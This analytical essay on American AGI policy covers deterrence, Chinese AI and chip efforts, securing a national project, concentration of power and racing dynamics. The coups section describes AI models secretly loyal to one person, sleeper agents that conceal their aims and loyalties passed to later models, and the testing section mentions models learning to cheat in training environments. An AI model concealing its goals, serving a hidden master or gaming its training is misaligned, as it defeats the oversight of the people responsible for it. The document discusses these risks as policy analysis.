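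Rehman and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja accuse them of mistaking self-defence for aggression, since the aggressor is the country that tries to dominate everyone else. But a government acting in self-defence can still start a war by accident.

The critics propose widely differing alternatives. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other states could monitor more easily. This would prevent dangerous AI well in advance, but it would also delay useful AI. Mazarr would have Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI industries, while each dispersed and protected its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a strike.

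The objections weaken the claim that threats would prevent a race more than the claim that China would try to slow an American project down. In Root's simple one-round model, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. If an American project had a lead of only a few months, a few successful acts of sabotage could use up the time that Aschenbrenner wanted to spend on safety.

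### Theft as a cheaper response

China might prefer to steal a copy of an American system rather than sabotage it. Theft would avoid the dangers of an attack and give China a system it could use. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and that this could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter on their article who defended MAIM described theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

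Theft could therefore make war less likely, as Katzke and Futerman's warning about good security implied. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which might choose preventive war because its AI industry is weak, if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Arnold adds that the spying a state needs to watch a rival's progress can also help it catch up, so the rival can't tell which purpose a captured spy was serving.

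### What Chinese officials and companies have said about AGI

China could also respond to an American programme with one of its own, and Lovely's dispute with Helberg did not settle whether China already had one. In April 2023 the Politburo, a small group of the Communist Party's top leaders, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe an ordinary chatbot, so the statement is weak evidence that China is racing to build AGI.

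The five-year plan that China released on 5 March 2026 puts much more weight on using AI. According to CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs*, the plan runs to 141 pages, mentions AI more than 50 times and contains an "AI+ action plan". The government wants to try robots in industries short of workers and introduce AI agents that need little human guidance. It also promises "hyper-scale" computing clusters and support for open-source AI. None of the measures CNA describes is a crash programme for AGI, though large computing clusters would be useful for one.

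Later official statements have a similar emphasis. In July 2026 several departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI in eight areas, including data, computing power, industry, training and ethics, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). In August a vice minister of industry said that manufacturers had largely integrated AI at every stage from research to maintenance. He put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 exaflops (quintillion operations a second) at the end of June, Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports. That figure covers the whole country, so it doesn't show how much computing power a single AGI project could use.

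The state magazine Beijing Review, in *A vision for AI development* (2026), calls AI a "core productive force" and values China's core AI industry at more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025. By that figure, China reached the 2030 target in its 2017 plan five years early, which supports Lovely's reading of the plan.

Some company heads have been much more direct about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the eventual goal was superintelligence. Arnold's claim that China's top laboratories describe their aims in terms of the national goal of AI leadership by 2030 is therefore not true of all of them. The two men's statements show that leading Chinese companies want to build AGI, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but not that the state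 has made it a national project.

Most specialists read the official documents as plans for economic growth. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNA that Beijing wants AI and robotics to raise productivity in factories, logistics, schools and hospitals. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese official thinking find no fear of an approaching strategic defeat. By his account, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. In *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, an introduction to translated Chinese documents, Cowhig (2026) says the country's leaders have been asking how AI could help build the China that Xi Jinping's doctrine describes. Cowhig regards talk of an AI doomsday as a distraction, so he may be quick to notice Chinese writers who agree.

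Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones, but they cite no Chinese evidence. The assumption is reasonable for an American military planner, because overestimating a rival's foresight is less dangerous than underestimating it, but it doesn't show what Chinese leaders have decided.

Chinese policy on open models is better evidence of whether Beijing wants to be the only government with AGI. Tilly Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, told CNA that Beijing had studied open-source AI carefully and chosen to make it a flagship. A government that wanted sole possession of AGI would have good reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models. Beijing might still do so once the models become more dangerous or valuable.

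### The secret project to build chip machines

China has used something like the methods of the Manhattan Project to develop chipmaking equipment. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* described a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen where engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

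Former ASML engineers used false names there, even with colleagues they recognized. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Many of its staff slept at work during the week, and teams didn't know what the others were doing. About 100 recent graduates took machines apart and rebuilt them while a camera filmed each desk. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

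People with knowledge of the work, speaking anonymously, compared it to the Manhattan Project. Chinese officials had not made the comparison publicly and did not respond to Reuters. The project was not directly about AGI, but coverage soon blurred the distinction. Semafor used the headline *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), although its article correctly described a machine for making chips. Those chips could be used to train an AGI, but China would want them for phones and weapons anyway.

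Progress since then has been uneven. In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began mass-producing an older type of lithography machine and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year, according to figures in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October another Chinese company, Landau Flint, exhibited an EUV light source and said that mass production was three to five years away. It claims that one of its models produces more than 15 watts, but a commercial machine needs hundreds, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). A week later, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) still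 described a large gap.

The Shenzhen laboratory shows that the Chinese state can run a large technical project in secret and will do so when it thinks the goal is important enough. The lack of public evidence for a Chinese AGI programme is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

### Would an American programme provoke a Chinese one?

People who fear provocation claim that China isn't racing to AGI now and that an American state programme would persuade it to start. The first claim fits the public record reasonably well. The chip project is the best evidence for the second, because its dates can be compared with American actions.

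In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. In 2019 it restricted American sales to Huawei. China launched its drive to recruit foreign-trained chip experts that same year, and Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort, which would also have begun around 2019. In 2022 Washington greatly extended the controls. One of Reuters's sources said China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains".

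American pressure probably made China hurry to build a stronger technology industry, as the order of events suggests, but China already had that goal. Its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015. The pressure also stopped Chinese companies from buying what they needed. An American AGI project would threaten China without depriving it of anything at first, so China's response might be slower or take another form.

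CNA reported that the five-year plan the Chinese government published 16 months after the November 2024 recommendation was mainly about spreading AI through the economy. This is slight evidence against the idea that China would respond to an advisory report alone, but it is little help in predicting how China would respond if Congress paid for a crash programme and put the Pentagon in charge.

Advocates reply that China will race anyway. Helberg claimed it had already started, and Aschenbrenner expected it to compete hard once its leaders understood what AGI could do. Advocates could now cite the five-year plan's promise to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, the computing clusters and the secrecy in Shenzhen. In April 2025 Dutch intelligence also warned that China was using extensive espionage to get Western technology. Leading Chinese AI companies must help the state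 when it asks, so Beijing could turn a private effort into a public one without announcing it.

The advocates' best argument is that American companies already pursue AGI openly. If that hasn't alarmed China, a government project might not either, and if it has, restraint in Washington would come too late. The counterargument is that a government project would change the purpose of the work. Chinese leaders can regard a company's model as a product, but they would have trouble seeing a Pentagon programme to beat them to AGI that way.

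The reply also creates a problem for its supporters, because Chinese leaders who believe in AGI strongly enough to race for it whatever the United States does may also believe in it strongly enough to sabotage an American project. As Katzke and Futerman pointed out, the United States has nobody to beat if those leaders don't believe in AGI. An advocate can argue that China would compete fiercely but not attack, for fear of nuclear war. That is plausible, and Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about sabotage support it, but it needs a separate argument.

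The two views differ on when signs of a Chinese national AGI programme should appear. If China will race anyway, they should appear even while the United States has no programme of its own. The state would send scarce advanced chips to one organization instead of spreading them through industry. Companies would stop releasing the weights of their best models, and leading researchers would disappear from conferences. If a US programme would provoke China into racing, these signs should stay rare until the United States starts one, and then multiply within a year or two.

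By late 2026 the public evidence fitted the second pattern better. Chinese companies were still releasing open models and the government was still promoting AI in every industry. An American programme would make the question much harder to answer, because a Chinese programme discovered afterwards would fit both views. Investigators would have to work out when it had begun by looking for budgets, recruitment drives or construction work from before the American announcement.

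## Secrecy, security and who would control a single project: the debate of winter and spring 2025

The main argument for secrecy is that the United States would gain little by building AGI first if China could copy the system as soon as it worked. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI set out this argument in April 2025 in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They examine what it would take to protect a government superintelligence project, but don't settle how the government should organize one. They conclude that private AI companies need much of the same protection even if the government never starts a project.

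The Harrises spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, who looked at it as saboteurs would. Perrigo reported in TIME (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*) that the Harrises said an unredacted version had circulated in the Trump White House. The public version blacks out many details because some of the attacks are so cheap.

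Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their claims, and some claims are stronger than others. A soldier who has destroyed similar equipment is well placed to judge how to cripple a data centre. The claim that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory is a judgement by former officials. The Harrises advise the government to assume that China already has all the laboratories' algorithmic secrets, but admit they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received them.

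### Weak points in buildings, parts and people

One of the soldiers thought he could destroy a key component of a large data centre for less than $20,000. When the Harrises asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he guessed six months to a year. The facility had cost about $2 billion. Fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but nobody had thought of it, because the companies that own data centres mostly plan for the threats listed in their customers' contracts.

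The parts are harder to fix, because most American transformer substations contain Chinese components and some data centre equipment has no supplier outside China. *America's Superintelligence Project* singles out the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power. It has direct access to the server's hardware and keeps working when the server is switched off. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70 percent of the world's supply. A former intelligence official told the Harrises that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to final assembly, which would take many years. The Harrises accept that perfect security is impossible and suggest making attacks traceable enough for the United States to threaten retaliation.

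Computers also leak information through electromagnetic signals, sound and vibration. The Harrises watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone. They think some governments might extract model weights in similar ways, although other researchers have argued that such leaks carry too little data for that. The usual defences include shielding and keeping servers well away from outer walls, so a company would have to plan for them before construction.

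Some of the security weaknesses are inside the AI companies. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone access and copy the weights of the company's most valuable model unnoticed. He said that staff had reported both flaws and that managers didn't fix them for months.

Staff could also be spies, willingly or not. According to the Harrises' intelligence sources, the Chinese government pressures researchers, both its own citizens and some US citizens, by threatening the jobs, health care or freedom of their relatives in China. A senior researcher at one leading American laboratory said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. A project that excluded them all would lose much of the talent it needed. The Harrises call Chinese researchers invaluable and want a faster way to vet and hire foreigners, but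 their proposed investigations of family ties would still fall hardest on people of Chinese descent, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

### What stolen weights do to a lead

Suppose an American project finishes training a model in January, 12 months before China could train an equally good one. If a Chinese spy copies the weights in February, the lead falls to one month. *America's Superintelligence Project* points out that China could even pull ahead, because it could add its own discoveries to the stolen model and would still have the money it had set aside for training.

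The United States would keep some advantages. A country with five times as many chips can run five times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work on a problem for longer. The Harrises therefore want a large reserve of computing power for running models as well as training them. The thief would also lack some of the skill needed to build the next model, unless the stolen system could do AI research itself.

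Theft would do the most damage to Aschenbrenner's plan to use a US lead to make time for safety work, because a government that paused development without knowing about the theft would let China take the lead.

Sabotage can also make a model's weights easier to steal, because a project that loses its best-protected data centre has to stop or move its work to a less secure one. Some of the Harrises' sources, including former National Security Agency officers, thought that under the existing system China would most likely wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, then steal its model, damage its equipment and complete the work in China.

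Chinese agencies spy on American companies, which American agencies can't legally do. The Harrises conclude that China may at times understand OpenAI's newest work better than the US government does, and that the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories.

### What a protected project would need

One expert told the Harrises that reaching even the fourth of RAND's five security levels would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment. Level five would almost certainly require new buildings, since several teams studying the question had provisionally concluded that existing data centres could not be upgraded that far.

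*America's Superintelligence Project* therefore calls for a new data centre far from any city, designed with the intelligence agencies from the start. Researchers would leave San Francisco, hand over their phones and laptops for inspection and accept continuous monitoring. The Harrises expect many of the best researchers to agree because they see the work as a calling.

They think the project would need more than guards and walls. Their security sources insisted on a team that actively hunted for spies and attacked rival programmes. Their strategy puts delaying China's progress first, ahead of securing American laboratories and building superintelligence. They admit that this risks escalation but argue that the existing race does too. But an American programme that begins by sabotaging China's would give Beijing a much stronger reason to retaliate than a research project would.

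The Harrises thought the Department of Energy was best suited to supervise the project, since it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that any department could run the work day to day. The companies would do that, while officials oversaw security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would keep paying for better AI and earn money from models that were safe to sell. Total spending would probably be well above the $300 billion that the big cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

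### What secrecy costs

A secret project would have fewer people to find its mistakes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competing companies have reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A merged laboratory would have no such competitors, and academics and ordinary users couldn't test a classified model.

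Staff would also find it harder to raise the alarm. The Harrises heard from dozens of people in government and industry that AI companies already use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. Many insiders doubted that their managers would act on signs that a model was deceiving people. *America's Superintelligence Project* therefore recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report problems and direct contact between researchers and the people overseeing them.

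The same document proposes an order that would let laboratories dismiss staff after a background check without facing a lawsuit. A manager could use the check as a pretext to dismiss a researcher who had reported a bad test result. If the result was classified, the researcher couldn't explain the dispute to a journalist or a new employer. Whistleblower protections would help only if someone outside the project had the clearance to hear the complaint and the authority to act on it.

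The Harrises want money that the project can carry over from year to year, and they acknowledge that Congress gives up some power by granting it. They would also exempt the site from environmental rules and limit lawsuits against it. They prefer a remote site partly because town records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal too much. Each of these proposals has a sensible purpose, but together they would remove most of the ways an outsider could find out what the project was doing or slow it down. A few members of Congress with clearances could still ask questions, but they couldn't take the answers to independent experts. Courts would also struggle to scrutinize the project, because the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

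The Harrises want the project to be able to stop if it finds a serious security breach, evidence that it can't control superintelligence, or signs that oversight is failing. But the officials deciding whether to stop would depend on information from inside the project, and secrecy would make that information harder to check.

### Whether the project could stay secret

Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that a superintelligence project couldn't hide its energy use. They thought gas turbines could quickly supply 3 to 5 gigawatts at one site, about as much as Utah uses. Spreading the computing across several states would make each site less conspicuous, but intelligence specialists warned that the cables between the sites would be too easy to attack.

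Private researchers can already follow the construction of such sites. Epoch AI ranks the largest AI data centres by power and has a 2026 figure for Colossus 2. Their owners aren't trying to hide them, so the ranking doesn't prove that a government couldn't hide one. But China has spies and satellites and supplies many of the parts, so it would probably see at least as much as a research group does.

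The project could therefore keep its model weights, methods and test results secret, but probably not its existence or rough size. China would see enough to feel threatened, but it wouldn't see the safeguards that might reassure it or Americans who feared the project.

Some security measures don't require a single project. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) called on the government to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, share information about threats with companies and pay for security research. It argued that no company can defend alone against weaknesses that the whole industry shares. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives another reason to protect the sector widely. More than half of federal agencies are adopting AI agents, so an attack on an ordinary data centre could interrupt government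 services as well as research. Securing only one AGI project would leave those data centres exposed.

### One project or several

In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asked whether Western AGI development should be merged into one project. Their work, which they describe as a rough research note, considers how a merger would affect racing, security and power. They updated their answer in March 2025.

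Merging American AI companies into one project would reduce racing between them, though possibly by less than people expect. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Separate companies also sometimes compete on safety as well as speed.

A single project could widen or narrow the American lead over China. Combining the companies' chips should speed up American work, and a bigger lead would leave more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories or trying to slow American work, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. Forethought adds that if Washington justified the merger by the need to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would be politically harder, even with a comfortable lead.

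A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also be the most attractive target in the world, so attackers would try harder and start earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Forethought thinks the extra security would do more to keep AI from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to overcome it. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves as a condition of selling their models.

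Forethought worries most about concentration of power. A company with competitors has to sell its best systems or lose customers, but a monopoly can keep them for itself. A single project would also become closely tied to the government, merging two centres of power that might have restrained each other. The project's designers could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But its leaders could later drop those rules, whereas a company can't ignore its competitors without going out of business.

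Forethought thinks merging AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It is more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good.

That conclusion depends heavily on the alternative. Forethought compares a single project, whose checks it expects to be weak, with several companies that it thinks the government can regulate fairly well. If the government can't regulate them, the case for several companies is weaker. Having several projects also creates more opportunities for an accident. If each of three projects has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent. The real risks wouldn't be independent, because the companies use similar methods. A single project with more chips might also take bigger risks. But someone who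 worries more about loss of control than about tyranny could reasonably prefer a single project.

### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst form of concentrated power, arguing that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to overthrow an established democracy. This AI would be well beyond the systems of 2025, surpassing the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking. The paper describes three ways such AI could help them.

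The first is to replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation even a dictator needs with robots and AI, so that a leader would need far fewer human supporters. Aschenbrenner similarly feared that a chief executive could do without staff. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military crisis in which a president insists that new combat robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but don't specify which takes priority. When the two conflict, some of the robots follow the president.

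An AI could also be secretly loyal to someone, behaving normally in tests and serving them later. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agent" models that conceal their aims. Building a sophisticated hidden loyalty into a leading model would currently take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. Once AI does the research, a chief executive could have it do this work without telling anyone else. Each generation of models could then pass the loyalty to the next, and it could eventually reach a military system.

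Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, within four months of AI fully automating AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at the recent pace. If that happened, a release delay of a few months would put insiders ahead of everyone else by about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They could use this advantage to find weaknesses in the constitution, spread propaganda or take control of military machines.

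A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, connects the last of these dangers with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. The post considers a scenario from Davidson and colleagues' work in which someone uses an AI that is very good at hacking to disable some autonomous weapons and take over others during a constitutional crisis. Besides a model that is good at hacking, this would require armed forces that depend heavily on autonomous weapons.

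### Which of these dangers a national project would change

Davidson and colleagues imagine a "Project Prometheus", which the US government sets up in 2030 to merge all leading AI work. Its director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his work, and has his AI build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. No outside organization is advanced enough to detect it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots that the Army thought were its own.

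The story shows how a national project could make all three dangers worse, though its designers could reduce some of them. The table combines points from Davidson and colleagues and from Forethought, and adds some that follow from them.

| Danger | How a single national project could make it worse | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | The government and the AI developer are less independent, so fewer people can refuse a leader's demand | Congress could decide by law whose orders the AI follows |
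| AI with hidden loyalties | No rival developer has the skill to check the models, and every agency relies on the same ones | Better security would make it harder for foreign spies or a single employee to tamper with training |
| Exclusive access | No competitor forces the project to share its best systems | The law could guarantee access for auditors and for both parties in Congress |

The improvements depend on good design, but most of the problems come from having only one project. Hidden loyalties in AI models are the clearest example. If two developers are about equally advanced, each can examine the other's models, and the armed forces can buy from both. If one developer is far ahead, the only auditors skilled enough to find a hidden loyalty would work for that developer, and the AI they used might share the loyalty.

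A merger could lower the risk of a coup in some ways by reducing racing between US developers. That would leave more time for testing, and Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to get AI loyal to themselves past critics most easily when everyone is in a hurry. They still conclude that the risk of a coup is a reason against merging, and that governments should merge projects only if other dangers make it necessary.

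### The reply that companies are no safer

Leaving AI to companies doesn't spread power very widely. Davidson and colleagues themselves think company leaders are most likely to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. They expect the number of leading developers to shrink as training gets more expensive, though they note that the number of groups training near the frontier had been rising. As of April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever held the top score on one difficult test of scientific knowledge that they cite.

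A company's own checks may also be weak. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the function of the company's new board was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. A president faces elections, Congress and the courts, but voters can't remove a chief executive, and a company needn't tell the public what its unreleased models can do.

The reply is strong if private development would end with one dominant company anyway. The choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one that at least answers to an elected government. The reply is weaker while several companies compete, because they restrain each other and the state can restrain all of them. If the government ran the only project, nobody else in the country would have comparable power to restrain it. Secrecy would also weaken oversight by the courts and Congress, which is the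 main reason to trust the government more than a company.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* treats private power as a serious danger but does not propose that the state take over. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission use competition law to stop a handful of technology companies from dominating AI. That could preserve several developers, but competition law works slowly and would not protect them from spies.

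The Harrises respond to the worry about concentrated power by comparing the United States with China. They argue that an American project could have checks and balances, while a superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would in practice belong to Xi Jinping. That is a good reason to prefer an American project to a Chinese one, but it doesn't help Americans choose between a single national project and several companies.

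### Ways to divide control

Keeping several projects is the simplest remedy for a hidden loyalty in an AI system, because the government can turn to another supplier or get a second opinion. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several developers and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. However, having several projects also means more sites to guard and more laboratories where something can go wrong.

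If the government merges the projects anyway, it can divide control inside the new one. Separate teams could write a model's rules, prepare its training data and train it, so that nobody could insert a hidden loyalty alone. Two people would review every piece of code. Staff would store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, and weights that were later tampered with would no longer match it. Congress could approve the appointment and dismissal of senior officials.

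*America's Superintelligence Project* proposes controls modeled on those for nuclear weapons. Separate leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would have to agree on major decisions, and nobody could use a highly persuasive model alone. But the operator of a nuclear weapon has only a few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch, while an AI user can ask for almost anything. A second person would therefore have to understand each request well enough to refuse it. The Harrises don't say how that would work, but they list it among the questions the project's designers would have to answer.

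Another approach is to restrict what the AI itself will do. Developers write a document, often called a model spec, that describes how a model should behave. Davidson and colleagues want these documents to require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into an AI. Independent auditors with access to the training data and code would test whether the models followed the rules. This remedy is unusually compatible with tight security because the rules could be public, with some parts removed, even if the weights stayed secret.

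These restrictions have two weaknesses. In a constitutional crisis, people disagree about what the law is, and the AI might have to choose between their interpretations based on what its operators had told it. The developers also need versions without the restrictions for research, and a senior official might use one of those instead. Davidson and colleagues suggest logging every use of such versions, requiring several people's permission, or not making them at all.

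These internal checks conflict with the Harrises' view that only a small group should know about the project's main decisions. A partial solution is to guard some secrets more closely than others. Copying the weights would help China a great deal, so few people should have access to them. A list of who uses the most powerful models, and for what, would help China much less and would be very useful to a congressional committee. Classifying both equally would weaken oversight for little extra security.

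A multinational body would divide control between countries. It could be modelled on Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Intelsat's members invested and voted roughly in proportion to their expected use of the system, and the United States began with a share of about 61 percent. A similar AGI project could let the United States lead while giving allies a share of the profits and some say over how the AI was used. A president who wanted to use the AI against domestic opponents would then have to deal with foreign partners as well as Congress.

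In January 2026, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* collected papers on whether governments should build AGI together and what the best realistic version would look like. Forethought described most of the work as unfinished and said it didn't plan to continue that line of research.

More partners would mean more people to vet and more governments for China to spy on. An alliance of democracies also wouldn't calm China's fears unless China could join. The Harrises found no national security professional who took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They wanted technology that could verify a treaty even if the parties didn't trust each other, such as monitoring built into chips, but thought it was years away.

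Satellites were also easier to share. If the United States had left Intelsat, its partners could have built their own satellites, but if it hosted a joint AGI project and then kept the machines, its partners might be unable to catch up. They would need leverage over the host from the beginning, such as data centres on their own territory or control over essential supplies. The Netherlands and Taiwan already have leverage through supplies, as long as the project still needs new chips.

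## Testing under time pressure: from early race models to the incidents of 2026

A national project could deploy a dangerous AI because its managers ran out of time to test it, even if the project kept out every spy and obeyed the law. Critics of a crash programme think this is likely, partly because of where testing falls in the schedule.

### The checks between training and use

Some checks come before or during training. AI models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in settings called environments, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If a model can get a high score by cheating, it learns to cheat, so staff have to inspect the environments and repair or remove the bad ones.

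More checks follow once the model exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these checks for Astra, a model the company judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Staff measured its abilities with automated tests and expert trials. Red teams, which play the part of attackers, tried to get it to help with cyberattacks. Other tests gave Astra extremely hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat. OpenAI also added filters against harmful requests and monitors that stop unauthorized actions, both of which needed testing.

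Testing takes weeks. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability and confirmed it on 1 September, after further tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A project that ran its AI researchers on 100,000 chips would need roughly 20,000 more to monitor them, and its managers would be tempted to use those chips for research instead.

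Suppose a project has to deliver its AI by 1 September and plans to finish training at the end of June, leaving nine weeks for testing. If training overruns by five weeks, only four are left, because testing comes last and the deadline is fixed. If testers then find a fault in the third week that takes two weeks to fix, the managers must either miss the deadline or deliver a model that nobody has retested.

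Developers short of time probably won't drop the tests of whether the AI does its job, because the customer would notice. They can more easily cut work that nobody will miss until something goes wrong, such as repeating tests after a fix, giving outsiders time to examine the model, looking into odd results that may mean nothing, or monitoring models that only staff use. Competing with a rival has much the same effect as a deadline, except that developers don't know when the rival will finish.

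### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how much safety teams would give up when competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

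The size of *µ* determines whether capability or risk-taking matters more. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution. If *µ* is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than one point, so dropping precautions seldom changes who wins. If *µ* is 0.5, the weakest team can always beat a fully careful leader by taking enough risk.

The last variable is enmity, *e*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

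Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. They start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, which they thought was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. If all the teams are equally careful, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. It loses *ε*/*n*, the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

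*s* = *µ*/(*en*), with a maximum of 1.

If two teams have maximum enmity and a *µ* of 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/(1 × 2), or 0.5. The race then has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, and each team's average payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and its average payoff would be 0.5, but each would then gain by secretly cutting safety a little.

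If a team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. In the two-team example, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4.

If everyone knows everything, the safety level depends on the leader's margin over the next team, Δ:

*s* = Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only if it keeps its safety level to about 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the rival could cut its own safety level to just below 0.2 and finish first. The rival would accept such poor odds because it places no value on the leader's success.

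Here is the overall chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the risk, and so does a technology that rewards risk-taking more than skill. More teams usually raise it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams.

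Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. This is a problem for supporters of treaties or mutual sabotage, who want rivals to watch each other closely. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

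The model leaves out uncertain information about capability, different levels of enmity between different teams, and teams that react to each other over time, all of which the paper itself mentions. It also has no theft, no regulator, and no small accident to warn the teams before the disaster. Perhaps its most important simplification is that every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. Real developers test partly to find that out, so a developer that cuts testing makes its AI more dangerous and also loses the means of measuring the danger.

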